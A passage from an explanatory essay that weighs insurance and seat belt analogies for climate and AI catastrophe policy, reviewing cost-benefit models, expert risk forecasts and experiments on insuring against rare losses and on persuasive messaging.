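Jones then changes one assumption at a time. The best share of GDP falls to 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5% if people also care about a future generation as large as the present one. He also ran 10 million simulations in which the risk could be anything from 0 to 2% and the other assumptions varied widely. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. In about 65% of runs it was at least 1%, which for the US is more than $310 billion a year, and in 33% it was zero. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, that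 he couldn't give the exact number but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

In Jones's model, the best amount to spend is zero if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1% and the other central assumptions stay the same, because even the first dollar reduces the risk too little to be worth spending. It is also zero if the risk stays at 1% but spending is only a fifth as effective. The model therefore does not support using the insurance comparison to argue that a tiny chance of extinction always justifies some spending.

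His price per life is also questionable because officials usually derive such prices from what people will pay to avoid very small risks, often about 1 in 10,000 a year, and he applies it to a risk a hundred times larger. His model allows for money becoming more valuable to people as they spend more of it, but it still prices each death separately, even though everyone might die together.

### Shulman and Thornley's cheaper policy

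In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley propose a package of government measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume that the package would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points.

With a world population of just under 9 billion, each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. The package would therefore save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the range the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then suppose that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounting at 7% a year leaves $646 billion, still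 well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive, so the argument doesn't rest on concern for future generations.

The weak point is the assumption that the package would reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. To defend it, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit the evidence about our own, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This makes the number sound modest, but it restates the assumption without giving evidence for it.

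Shulman and Thornley have better evidence for pandemics. One estimate put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. If the pandemic measures cut the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8%, they would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than they cost. This calculation doesn't depend on any forecast of human extinction. The pandemic measures account for roughly $300 billion of the $320 billion in spending that Shulman and Thornley itemise.

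AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion, which by the same arithmetic would be worth spending if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. The whole package costs around 0.13% of GDP a year, less than a hundredth of the figure in Jones's central case, although all three authors value lives in much the same way. Jones asks how much a country should spend before another dollar is no longer worthwhile, whereas Shulman and Thornley ask whether a particular package is worth its cost. Their approach makes it much easier to describe the policy as a modest premium.

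### Where the comparison breaks down

All these calculations treat prevention as a purchase, but no climate or AI policy can offer a payout as fire insurance does. Skeptical Science, a website that supports climate action, concedes that no "intergalactic insurance agency" can lend humanity a spare planet. When Murphy posted his argument on his blog as *Are Climate Change Mitigation Policies Like a Form of Insurance?* (2014), one reader objected that an insurance contract defines exactly what triggers a payment, and another thought seat belts were a better analogy. A third replied that the two are alike where it matters, because in both cases people accept a sure loss to avoid an uncertain one. This is a fair defence of the calculations, but without a contract, nobody has to compensate people if the protection fails.

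Insurance can't compensate for a catastrophe that strikes everyone, because no unharmed customers remain to pay premiums, and this strengthens the case for prevention. Governments often ignore risk aversion when they assess projects, on the theory that a risk spread over millions of taxpayers almost disappears. Kaufman points out that this theory fits a project with uncertain returns, where each taxpayer bears a tiny share of any loss, but not a threat to civilisation, since sharing that threat with others doesn't make it smaller for each person. He criticised the US government for leaving risk aversion out of its estimates of the harm from carbon emissions.

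Murphy also objected that people choose to buy fire insurance, whereas a carbon tax forces everyone to pay. He compared it to the Affordable Care Act, which angered many Americans by requiring them to buy health insurance. Compulsion is hard to avoid here, because anyone who declined to pay would enjoy the safer climate anyway. Most US states already require car insurance, because drivers can injure other people. Still, comparing a tax to a voluntary purchase leaves out the compulsion, which is what opponents mind most. Murphy also objected that the danger is far off, and likened climate policy to insuring a grandchild's apartment on a moon colony in 2100. This objection is weaker for AI, since Jones expects the danger within about 10 years.

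Uncertainty about whether the policy works weakens the argument more. Murphy's customer would pay up to 8.6% to remove a 1 in 500 chance of losing 90%. If the policy only halves that chance, it is worth at most about 4.2%, and if it cuts the chance by a tenth, about 0.8%. Lesser, in *False Security*, argues that nobody can know how far climate policy reduces the risk, and that neither the Paris Agreement nor President Obama's plan for power plants would measurably affect the world's climate. His point is strongest against one country acting alone. Manski notes that mainstream climate researchers have long cited the small effect of any single country as a reason to act together. A household's insurance, by contrast, takes effect without its neighbours' cooperation.

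Precautions can also cause harm. Buying fire insurance rarely starts fires, but experts disagree about what many measures against nuclear war would do, as Shulman and Thornley acknowledge. Slowing AI down might delay medical treatments that it would help to discover. In earlier work, Jones found that if AI makes people live longer, it can be worth accepting fairly large risks to get it. If a precaution leads to deaths, it is much harder to call it a modest premium, and the comparison with insurance doesn't prompt listeners to look for such harms.

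### Can anyone trust the probabilities?

Murphy complained that insurers have solid records of fires and car crashes but that climate catastrophes exist only in computer models. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more thorough version of this complaint about AI. They consider what could justify a probability estimate. Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents among similar drivers, but nothing like human extinction by AI has ever happened. Scientists can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they know the physics and have observed thousands of small impacts. No comparable theory exists for AI, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement.

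Those judgements vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and a quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more. The median for forecasters with strong records on other questions was 0.38%. If the risk is the same in every decade, 0.38% by 2100 is about 0.05% per decade, and the best choice in Jones's central case would be to spend nothing. The experts' median of 3% is about 0.4% per decade, close to the 0.5% at which Jones would spend 8.3% of GDP a year.

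Track records can't show which group to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except that they never give any event less than a 1% chance. Under a common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that this person is worse than a perfect forecaster. They conclude that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on such estimates, because citizens are entitled to an explanation they can check. They also warn that multiplying billions of deaths by an arbitrary probability can justify almost any measure, as in Pascal's wager.

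However, a probability can be unreliable without being low. Suppose a person thinks the chance of losing 90% of their income is equally likely to be 1% or 1 in 100,000. Someone certain of the higher figure would pay up to 29% of income to remove the risk, and someone certain of the lower figure would pay up to about 0.05%. The undecided person should pay up to 18%. Doubt about the probability hardly weakens the case for paying, because the higher figure accounts for almost all of the average probability.

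Many people also dislike ambiguity itself and give extra weight to the worse possibility, which raises the premium further. Barnett, Brock and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy*, examine when greater concern about uncertainty should lead to more proactive climate policy. It shouldn't always, because people can be just as unsure about the precaution. If strict limits on AI might make a disaster more likely, a person who dislikes ambiguity also has a reason to avoid the limits.

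Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. That is also a forecast about an unprecedented event, so it is open to the objections they raise against other people's forecasts. They answer that whoever wants to restrict freedom bears the burden of proof, but this is a political principle and doesn't show which course is safer. They prefer policies that would do some good even if the risk is negligible. Thatcher defended energy efficiency on the same grounds, and Shulman and Thornley's pandemic measures would also qualify. Fire insurance wouldn't, because it is useless if the house can't burn, and neither would safety research that is useful only if AI turns out to be dangerous.

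## Do people treat insurance and seat belts as ordinary precautions?

Researchers who observe people deciding whether to buy insurance have found that many ignore unlikely losses, including ruinous ones. Yet advocates who compare climate or AI policy to fire insurance assume that people readily pay to guard against rare disasters. Most people in Stephen Schneider's lecture audiences had fire insurance, which seemed to support this assumption.

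In an experiment reported in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses*, Slovic, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1977) had people play a farming game that involved many decisions, including whether to insure the farm against each of five natural hazards. Every policy cost $500 and every hazard had an expected loss of $495, so the policies differed only in whether they covered a likely small loss or an unlikely large one.

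| Chance of the loss | Size of the loss | Players who insured |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $247,500 | 33% |
| 1% | $49,500 | 45% |
| 5% | $9,900 | 52% |
| 10% | $4,950 | 49% |
| 25% | $1,980 | 73% |

A player who suffered the largest loss would have lost the farm. A risk-averse player should want insurance against that loss most, but fewer players bought it than any other policy. Two thirds went without it, while almost three quarters paid $500 to avoid a one-in-four chance of losing $1,980. An insurance framing of catastrophic risk refers to the kind of policy that covers the largest loss.

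The researchers considered two explanations. Perhaps each extra dollar of loss hurts less the more a person has already lost, so people would rather risk a big loss than accept a certain small one. Or perhaps people ignore any danger whose probability falls below some threshold. A year later, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, leaned towards the second explanation. They argued that people can only worry about so many things, and get on with their lives by ignoring dangers such as falling elevators, bursting dams and exploding televisions. They also thought that many people see insurance as an investment and prefer policies that are likely to pay out. That would be a problem for presenting climate and AI policy as insurance, because such policy never pays out.

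For *Insurance Purchase for Low-Probability Losses*, Laury, McInnes and Swarthout (2008) ran a new experiment to address possible flaws in the earlier ones. They too held the expected loss constant, along with the insurer's markup, but their participants bought more insurance against the less likely losses. They concluded that if people underinsure against catastrophes in real life, something other than the low probability must be responsible.

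Kunreuther and Pauly (2004) suggest in *Neglecting Disaster* that people may not insure against rare events because finding out the true probability takes time and effort, and they may reasonably decide not to bother. In *Insurance Decisionmaking for Rare Events*, they told participants in an online experiment exactly how likely a hurricane was and how much it would cost them. About 63% then made choices consistent with standard economic theory. Rarity alone probably doesn't deter people from buying insurance if someone they believe tells them the odds. An advocate for climate or AI policy has a harder job, because experts disagree about the odds of the worst outcomes.

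### Why averages mislead

The average response in these experiments may not describe any of the participants. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) had people bid real money to insure against losing $4, with probabilities from 1% to 90%. The average bid was close to the expected loss except at 1%, where some people bid nothing and others bid far more than the expected loss of 4 cents. When the researchers raised the loss to $40 and kept the probability at 1%, the split remained after 50 rounds of bidding.

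People are also divided over insurance when the stakes are large. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger, 2012) found that many people would pay nothing to insure against a very unlikely loss, while many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the researchers left the probability ambiguous, fewer people refused to pay and the others offered more. This is mildly encouraging for advocates, because the probabilities they cite are nearly always ambiguous. *Regulating Consumer Demand in Insurance Markets* describes the same division among real buyers of catastrophe insurance, who tend to show either very little interest or "bizarre enthusiasm".

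People who hear an insurance framing may well divide in the same way. Those who would pay far more than the expected loss hardly need the comparison. Those who would pay nothing might buy fire insurance only because they have to, so an appeal to their prudence could fail to persuade them. Anyone testing such a message should therefore report how many people reject the policy outright, as well as average support.

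People do seem to be more cautious when a choice is described as insurance. *Exaggerated Risk* cites several studies that found this by offering people mathematically identical choices, sometimes as a gamble and sometimes as insurance. For example, more people might accept a certain loss of $10 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $1,000 if the $10 is called a premium. These studies are some of the better evidence for the insurance framing, but the participants knew the price, the odds and the size of the loss, and had no reason to doubt that the insurance would work.

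### What mortgage lenders did

Many people seem to neglect rare losses, yet fire insurance is common, which George Bernstein, then the US federal insurance administrator, attributed to pressure from lenders. In 1972 Senate subcommittee testimony quoted by Slovic and colleagues, he said that most property owners don't buy insurance voluntarily, however much they have at stake, and that most bought fire insurance only after banks and other lenders had united in requiring it. He thought car insurance was similar, and that many thousands of people would be unprotected unless the government were to "force that insurance down the throats of the drivers".

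A lender requires fire insurance because the house is its security for the loan. If the house burns down and the owner can't repay, the lender loses money too. Lenders are also in a better position than owners to take fires seriously. If each house has a 1 in 500 chance of a fire each year, an owner will probably never have one, but a bank with 100,000 mortgages should expect about 200 a year.

When the requirement is weaker, as with flood insurance, many people go without cover. The US government began offering subsidised flood insurance on a large scale in 1969. According to Kunreuther (1981), in *The Economics of Protection Against Low Probability Events*, few residents of flood-prone areas bought it unless they needed it for a new mortgage, and most insurance agents did little to promote it. Slovic and colleagues note that even subsidies covering 90% of the premium failed to raise sales.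 According to Bradt (2019), in *Comparing the Effects of Behaviorally-Informed Interventions on Flood Insurance Demand*, about 49% of households in high-risk areas of the US had flood insurance. Many households in these areas were legally required to have it, but the government enforced the rule poorly.

Earthquake insurance is an even better comparison, because mortgage lenders in California generally don't require it. Only about one in ten homeowners there has it, even though the state is known for earthquakes. Part of the reason is that the policies are expensive and have high deductibles, but the contrast with fire insurance is hard to explain by price alone.

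None of this proves that people would drop fire insurance if they could. Most owners who have paid off their mortgage keep their insurance, perhaps because they have come to value it or out of habit. But many of the homeowners who raised their hands for Schneider would have had a lender that required it.

### Selling flood insurance with words and pictures

Bradt wanted to know whether a better description of the risk could persuade people to insure without a mandate. He recruited 331 people online, kept 320, and asked them to imagine owning a $300,000 house on the US coast. The house had a 1% chance each year of a flood that would do $75,000 of damage, so the expected loss was $62.50 a month. Bradt showed each person one of four descriptions of the risk, chosen at random, and asked for the most they would pay for insurance.

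| What participants read | Would or might insure | Average they would pay per month |
|---|---|---|
| A 1% chance each year | 89% | $58 |
| A short lesson on probability, and "1 in 100" | 81% | $50 |
| A 1% chance each year, and 26% over 30 years | 89% | $61 |
| The same two figures, plus facts and pictures about coastal flooding | 99% | $71 |

The 26% is the chance of at least one flood during a typical 30-year mortgage (1 − 0.99³⁰). On its own, this figure raised the average by less than $3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The lesson on probability seems to have lowered the average. Bradt suspects the lesson drew attention to how unlikely a flood was, and so pushed the perceived risk below the threshold at which people start to care.

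After adjusting for differences between participants, such as whether they had been through a flood, Bradt estimated that the version with pictures and recent hurricane damage added $12.50 a month compared with the plain description. The effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant once he also adjusted for how worried people felt and how ready they were to prepare, so the pictures probably worked in large part by making people worry. The calmest descriptions, which are closest in tone to an insurance framing, had little or no effect.

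No one paid real money, which probably explains why so many were willing to insure. Bradt also took the averages near $62.50 as a sign that his participants could work out a fair premium, but $62.50 is also the midpoint of the $0 to $125 slider they answered on. Someone who had no idea what to pay and left the slider near the middle would have given about the same answer as someone who had worked out the fair premium.

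### When everyone has to pay

Climate policy, unlike flood insurance, depends on many contributors. In 2008, Manfred Milinski and colleagues designed a game to study this problem, which is called the collective-risk social dilemma. Six students each received €40. In each of ten rounds, each could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, an average of €20 per person, they all kept the money they had left. If it fell short, they all risked losing that money, with a probability the researchers had announced at the start.

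Ten groups played at each of three probabilities of loss. Five groups reached the target when the probability was 90%, one did at 50%, and none did at 10%.

The students' refusal to pay at a 10% risk is weak evidence that people won't pay for protection against an unlikely disaster, because the price was high. A student who paid a fair share ended up with €20 if the group succeeded. In a group where nobody paid, each student could expect to keep €4 on average when the risk was 90%, €20 when it was 50%, and €36 when it was 10%. At a 10% risk, the students would therefore have been paying €20 to avoid an expected loss of €4, and they might still have paid €5. The failures at 90% are more worrying, because half of the groups missed a target that was clearly worth reaching.

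Part of the reason was that the students couldn't talk to each other, according to le Roux (2017) in *Climate Change Catastrophes and Insuring Decisions*. Le Roux also describes a later version of the game in which Tavoni and colleagues let players announce what they intended to give. The announcements made groups more likely to succeed, but starting some players off richer than others made success less likely.

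In le Roux's own experiment, players bought insurance against what the instructions called a climate change catastrophe. At the University of Exeter, 719 people each took part in one of four versions. In the basic version, two strangers each started with 30 units of money and could contribute up to 4 units in each of five rounds. If their combined contributions reached 20 units, they were safe. Otherwise, there was an 80% chance that a catastrophe would wipe out everything they had left, but players in this version were not told the probability.

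Two thirds of the pairs bought the protection. When le Roux told players that catastrophes had struck at least 80% of the time in the past, the figure rose to 79%, though the increase could be chance (p = 0.069). When she replaced the partner with a computer that always paid its share, 81% of players secured the protection, a more reliable increase. In the last version, the government had supposedly assigned everyone a fair contribution, and players had to solve a simple maths problem to change it. Only 59% of pairs secured the protection. Le Roux thinks the default may have provoked some people to rebel, but the drop from 67% could easily be chance. About 27% of players did the maths to pay less, and 23% to pay more.

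Each player in the basic version had to decide whether to give up 10 of their 30 units. For someone who cares only about the average outcome, this is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above one in three. The players who paid must have assumed a fairly high probability or disliked not knowing it. There is some evidence that they disliked not knowing. Le Roux also asked everyone to bet on drawing either a ball whose frequency in an urn they knew or one whose frequency they didn't know. By her estimates, about 70% of those who preferred the known odds would secure protection in the basic version, compared with about 59% of those who preferred the unknown odds. Schade and colleagues similarly found that fewer people refuse to pay when the probability is ambiguous.

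People seem willing to pay towards shared protection when they think the danger is likely enough and trust others to contribute. Neither experiment tested whether people would pay a small amount to protect against a very unlikely disaster.

### Seat belts before the laws

In the 1970s most Americans didn't wear seat belts, although most knew they worked. Slovic and colleagues thought the explanation was much the same as for insurance. They estimated that only 1 car trip in 3.5 million ended in a death and 1 in 100,000 in a disabling injury. Each safe trip without a belt rewards the driver by saving a little effort, while a driver who wears one on a safe trip feels some discomfort and sees no benefit. Surveys in several countries had also found that 75 to 90% of drivers thought they were better than average.

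The danger looks very different over a lifetime. An American who makes 800 trips a year for 50 years makes 40,000 in all. If each trip carries the same independent risk, the chance of at least one disabling injury is:

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)⁴⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33

The same calculation gives a chance of death of about 0.01. Slovic and colleagues tested these figures on 79 people, mostly students, who had answered an advertisement in the University of Oregon's newspaper. One group read the risks per trip and the other the risks over 40,000 trips. Of those who read the risks per trip, 10% expected to change their use of seat belts as a result. Of those who read the lifetime risks, 39% expected to wear belts more. In the first group, 54% favoured a law requiring either seat belts or air bags, compared with 78% in the second.

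These results are weaker than they look because each set of figures came with an argument. People who read the risks per trip also read that wearing a belt was "just not necessary" and that the effort was unlikely to be repaid, while those who read the lifetime risks were told that belts were quite important and that the effort was likely to be repaid. No group saw only the numbers, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the longer time period. The participants were also only predicting their own behaviour, and the researchers warned that the effect might not last after many more safe trips.

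A larger study soon gave reason for doubt. Schwalm and Slovic (1982), in *Development and Test of a Motivational Approach and Materials*, turned the lifetime figures into radio and television announcements, in which a wry announcer told three drivers that one in three people would suffer a serious injury on the road. They divided 285 people aged 18 to 23 into eight groups. Four groups each heard or saw one version of the announcement, and a fifth got all the versions and then telephoned 16 times over the next month to hear it again. For comparison, one group watched a film about people whose belts had saved them, another watched a film about drunk driving, and the last got no message.

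Schwalm and Slovic observed participants' seat belt use as well as recording what they said. A parking attendant showed participants where to leave their cars and secretly noted whether they were wearing belts when they arrived and left at both sessions. Belt use rose from 14.4% at the first observation to 28.5% at the last, but the biggest rise, from 5.9% to 30.3%, was in the group that got no message. Some participants may have worked out what the attendant was doing. The researchers also wondered whether filling in a questionnaire about the risks of driving had itself prompted people to wear belts.

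Participants' reports did not match their observed behavior. In the group that kept telephoning, 31% said they wore belts more often than before, compared with 6% of those who got no message. If Schwalm and Slovic had relied on these reports instead of watching people, they could have concluded that the announcement worked very well. The same problem may affect any message test that asks people what they will do or support, which is how researchers usually test messages about climate and AI.

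The announcements also failed to persuade people that wearing a seat belt should be compulsory. A month later, more people in every group had turned against a fine for not wearing one than had come to support it. Many also disliked the ending of one version, in which the announcer had drivers promise to buckle up for life, and one objection was that it was "Boy Scout-ish".

### How belts became normal

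The US government tried for years to get people to wear seat belts. It required carmakers to install them in cars built after 1967, and later to add a device that stopped a car from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. Nearly 30% of drivers listed the device among the features they liked least in their new car, and Congress abolished the requirement. Congress then replaced a continuous buzzer with one that lasted four to eight seconds. A careful study of television advertisements in 1974 found that they had no effect on belt use. In 1979 only about 11% of drivers wore belts. Schwalm and Slovic noted that the federal government might find fines unacceptable, although other countries were using them effectively. *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity* put belt use at about one person in seven in the mid-1980s, after millions of dollars' worth of advertising.

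New York passed the first state law requiring adults to wear seat belts in 1984, and most states followed within a few years. Carmakers lobbied for these laws because a federal rule would have spared them from installing air bags or automatic belts if enough states passed such laws. National belt use had hardly changed in the decade before the laws, but it rose from about 14% in 1983 to 42% in 1987, and in recent years it has been a little over 90%. Stricter enforcement, better belts and further publicity campaigns contributed to the later increase.

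Many people resented being told to wear seat belts. Voters in Massachusetts and Nebraska repealed their states' belt laws in 1986, and both states passed new ones in the 1990s. New Hampshire refused for decades to require adults to wear belts. Many early laws were also weak, because police could fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for another reason.

Most people today put on a seat belt out of habit, without weighing the risk of each trip. The Association for Psychological Science's *Why People Buckle Up in Cars, But Not in Cabs* suggests that people are less likely to wear belts in taxis because they aren't in the habit or because a short trip through busy streets doesn't seem dangerous. If they were thinking mainly about the chance of a crash, they would have little reason to trust a stranger's driving more than their own.

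Fire insurance and seat belts may feel ordinary largely because lenders and governments required them. In 1983, six out of seven Americans didn't wear seat belts, so an advocate who compared a carbon tax to a seat belt would have been comparing it to a precaution most people didn't take. The comparison is a decent argument that people can come to see a rule they resented at first as common sense, but it does little to show that they naturally guard against unlikely disasters. It also partly answers Robert Murphy's objection that people choose fire insurance but can't refuse a carbon tax, since many people bought the insurance because a lender required it. However, if these precautions became familiar only after they were required, advocates can't count on the comparison to make a new policy feel ordinary before people have lived with it.

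People who neglect a precaution themselves may still support a rule requiring it. In the 1978 experiment, 54% favoured compulsory belts or air bags even after reading that belts weren't worth the trouble. Kunreuther mentions surveys from around 1980 in which most drivers wanted carmakers to install air bags, though few of them wore belts at the time. Advocates of climate and AI policy mostly want people to support a rule and seldom need them to buy anything, so low sales of flood insurance are only indirect evidence of how the public would receive an insurance framing. The kind of rule probably matters too, since drivers don't have to do anything to use an air bag but can be fined under a belt law.

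Lenders and safety officials could also see losses that individuals couldn't. Slovic and colleagues pointed out that a motorist thinks about one trip, while an official thinks about millions and knows that wider belt use is certain to save lives. Each has some justification for finding the other unreasonable. Nearly 45,000 people died in car accidents each year, so officials could point to actual deaths instead of asking people to imagine a disaster. They have no such record for a climate catastrophe or human extinction. Much like the motorist, they have seen only a long period in which it hasn't happened.

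## What happened when climate change was compared to protecting a house?

The closest published test of an insurance framing for climate change used a passage about protecting a house from flood and fire. *The Promise and Limitations of Using Analogies to Improve Decision-Relevant Understanding* (Raimi, Stern and Maki, 2017) compared this passage with two others, about a disease and a courtroom trial, and with a plain account of climate change. Readers of the house passage said it helped them think about the subject, but it reliably changed only one of the beliefs measured. The researchers did not ask these readers whether they supported any climate policy.

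### Three comparisons and a plain text

The researchers expected the disease comparison to work best. Stern had already made it in Behavioral Scientist's *Thinking Appropriately About Climate Change*, which asked readers to picture scientists as doctors and themselves as the guardian of a sick planet. The doctors have diagnosed a serious disease that will get worse without treatment. A sensible guardian asks how sure they are, what the treatments are and what side effects to expect. Stern thought the trial comparison was misleading because a jury must acquit unless the prosecution proves guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and that standard suits people who want to put off cutting emissions.

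In the disease comparison, Stern's guardian already has a diagnosis, whereas a homeowner buys fire insurance against a fire that will probably never happen. Even if the disease passage had worked very well, it would therefore have been poor evidence that people accept precautions against unlikely disasters.

Each of the three passages was about 350 words long. The house passage compared preparing for climate change to protecting a house against disasters such as flood and fire. Raimi and colleagues included it because other people had compared climate policy to "disaster preparedness or insurance against disasters", and they cited a 2010 *Washington Post* editorial titled "Climate insurance". They don't report whether the passage itself mentioned insurance or a premium. They called the comparison "home protection" in the question that checked whether participants had read their text. Their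 example of preparing for a disaster is building with fire-resistant materials, which makes a fire less likely or less damaging but pays the owner nothing afterwards. The passage is therefore similar to an insurance framing, but probably closer to self-protection.

In *Using 'real life' analogies to get past scientific uncertainty on climate change*, Hendricks describes this passage as comparing global warming to a natural disaster. That would be a different message, because it would show how bad the threat is without showing what a prudent person does about it, as the comparison with protecting a house does.

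A fourth group, the control, read about climate change without any comparison.

### What readers of the house passage believed

In June 2015 Raimi and colleagues recruited 400 US adults through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks, and paid them $1 each. They excluded 47 people who couldn't identify the comparison in their text. That left 353 people, of whom 89 had read the house passage, 92 the control text, 96 the disease passage and 76 the trial passage.

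On a five-point scale, participants rated the house passage 0.35 points more helpful than the control text, and the disease passage 0.77 points more helpful. They then rated their agreement with a series of statements, also from 1 to 5. The table shows how far each group's average differed from the control group's. An asterisk marks a difference that chance would produce less than 5% of the time if the passage had no effect.

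| Belief | House | Disease | Trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change is happening and people are a large cause | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| It will get worse if we do nothing | −0.07 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| It is hard to reverse | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| It may cause catastrophes greater than any seen before | 0.09 | 0.29* | 0.29* |
| It is hard to predict when and where serious damage will occur | 0.04 | 0.00 | −0.33* |
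| The activities that cause it also bring comfort and convenience | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Stopping it would be very disruptive to society | −0.01 | −0.17 | −0.30 |
| Reducing its causes matters because that reduces all the harms | 0.31* | 0.31* | 0.50* |

The house passage also had no reliable effect on knowledge of what causes climate change, or on estimates of how many climate scientists think people are causing it.

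The one reliable change, in the last row, is encouraging for advocates because people who want to reduce the causes of climate change should be more willing to support emission cuts. Political ideology didn't alter the effect, so there is no sign that the passage worked only on liberals. But the statement doesn't include a cost, so someone could agree with it and still think a carbon tax is too expensive.

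There is also some doubt that the house comparison caused the change. The trial passage raised the same belief even more, although the researchers had argued beforehand that a trial doesn't bring to mind dealing with underlying causes. Perhaps all three passages made this point more clearly than the control text did. Or the control group may have happened to contain people who cared less about reducing causes. The researchers compared all three passages with the same 92 people, so an unusual control group would make all three look effective.

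Raimi and colleagues expected a comparison with disaster preparedness to suggest that nobody can predict exactly when or where damage will occur, and that protection requires some sacrifice. People who read the house comparison were no more likely than the control group to agree that damage is hard to predict. They were also just as likely to think that stopping climate change would be very disruptive, which was the closest the study came to measuring views on the cost of climate policy.

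The study offers little evidence on whether the comparison sounds ordinary or alarmist. People who read the house comparison were about as likely as the control group to agree that climate change may cause unprecedented catastrophes, which is what advocates would hope for. But the researchers didn't ask readers how probable they thought a catastrophe was, how afraid they felt, or whether the writer seemed to be exaggerating.

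### Why the effect on policy support is unknown

The researchers ran a second study in December 2015 to test whether changes in belief led to changes in policy support. They left out the house and trial passages because their earlier results were unpromising, and compared only the disease passage with the control text. They recruited 200 people and analysed data from 190 of them.

Participants used a seven-point scale to choose between waiting until the dangers were certain and acting quickly to reduce fossil fuel use. They also rated nine policies, including an international treaty, a fuel tax based on emissions, stricter fuel efficiency rules for cars and more nuclear power plants. The disease passage had no reliable effect on any of these answers.

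The house comparison also failed to repeat most of its earlier success. In June, conservatives who read it had been clearly more likely than conservatives in the control group to agree that climate change may cause unprecedented catastrophes (d = 0.50). In December the difference was only 0.08. Raimi and colleagues suggested that warm weather might have made conservatives more receptive in June, or that the presidential campaign had made everyone more partisan by December. The June result may simply have been an overestimate, which is common when small studies find an effect.

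When the researchers pooled the two studies, the disease passage's effects on the eight beliefs ranged from 0.01 to 0.19, all below the level usually called small, and none was statistically significant. Most of the effects were larger among conservatives, at up to 0.30, but only the increase in their belief that climate change will get worse if unchecked was statistically significant.

The house passage's effect on the belief that reducing the causes of climate change is important was about 0.34 standard deviations, almost the same as the disease passage's 0.33 in the same study. When the researchers tested the disease passage again with a new control group, its effect fell to 0.05. Nobody has repeated the test of the house passage, and there is no obvious reason to expect its effect to shrink less.

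In a March 2017 Reddit question-and-answer session, published as *PLOS Science Wednesday*, the researchers explained that they wanted to help people understand climate change well enough to make their own decisions. They weren't trying to win support for climate policy, and some of what they hoped to teach, such as the benefits people get from burning fossil fuels, could reasonably make a reader less keen on cutting emissions. They also said that the house and trial comparisons "weren't very helpful", even though readers had rated both as more helpful than the control text.

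The disease passage shows that readers can find a text helpful without it changing their beliefs much. In December, readers rated it 0.69 points more helpful than the control text, nearly as large a gap as in June, but their beliefs hardly differed from the control group's. *An Evaluation of Metaphors in Climate Change Discourse* reports a similar result from interviews with thirty people without scientific training, who read short essays that used metaphors to explain climate change. They found the metaphors helpful and seemed more confident afterwards, but seldom used them in their own explanations.

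### What a study this small could miss

With about 90 people in each group, the house study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.42 or larger, but only about a one in four chance of detecting a true effect of 0.2. The results are therefore evidence against a large effect on most of the beliefs, but the study could easily have missed a small one.

In their answers on catastrophe, people who read the house comparison scored 0.09 points higher than the control group. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about −0.17 to 0.35. It includes no effect, but also an increase of 0.35 points, which an advocate would be happy to get from a text that takes two minutes to read.

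Raimi and colleagues thought future studies would need about 250 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2. That seems too low, since the usual figure is about 400, and 250 would give only about a 60% chance.

The sample also differed from the general public in ways that could have affected the results, since participants had chosen to do paid tasks online. Their agreement that climate change is happening and largely human-caused was already high, averaging about 4.2 out of 5, which left little room for a passage to raise it.

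### Comparisons in one sentence

Mother Jones' *How to Convince a Republican* (2014) describes an earlier study in which Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested comparisons much shorter than 350 words. They divided 1,104 people into 11 groups. One group read that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening, and another saw the figure as a pie chart. Eight groups read metaphors, and the last was a control group. Everyone estimated the level of scientific agreement before and after.

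One of the metaphors began with the question of whether readers would believe 97% of doctors who concluded that their child was sick, and then gave the plain sentence about climate scientists. Another version was about engineering. Scientific American's *How to Combat Distrust of Science* uses a similar comparison, in which the reader imagines a road sign stating that 97% of engineers consider the bridge ahead unsafe.

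The plain sentence raised estimates of scientific agreement by 17.88 percentage points and the pie chart by 14.38. All the metaphors also raised them, by roughly similar amounts, but by less than the sentence or the chart did. Since the doctor version included the plain sentence, the comparison seems to have added no benefit and may have distracted readers from the number. However, the exact ranking is uncertain because each group had only about 100 people.

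These metaphors are less like insurance than the house passage is. Someone who turns back at the bridge thinks it may well collapse, while someone who insures a house thinks it will probably be fine. Van der Linden and colleagues tried to extend people's trust in doctors and engineers to climate scientists, and they measured beliefs about scientific agreement, not support for a policy. Their result is a reason to doubt that a familiar comparison always improves a message, but it doesn't show how people would respond if told that a carbon tax is like fire insurance.

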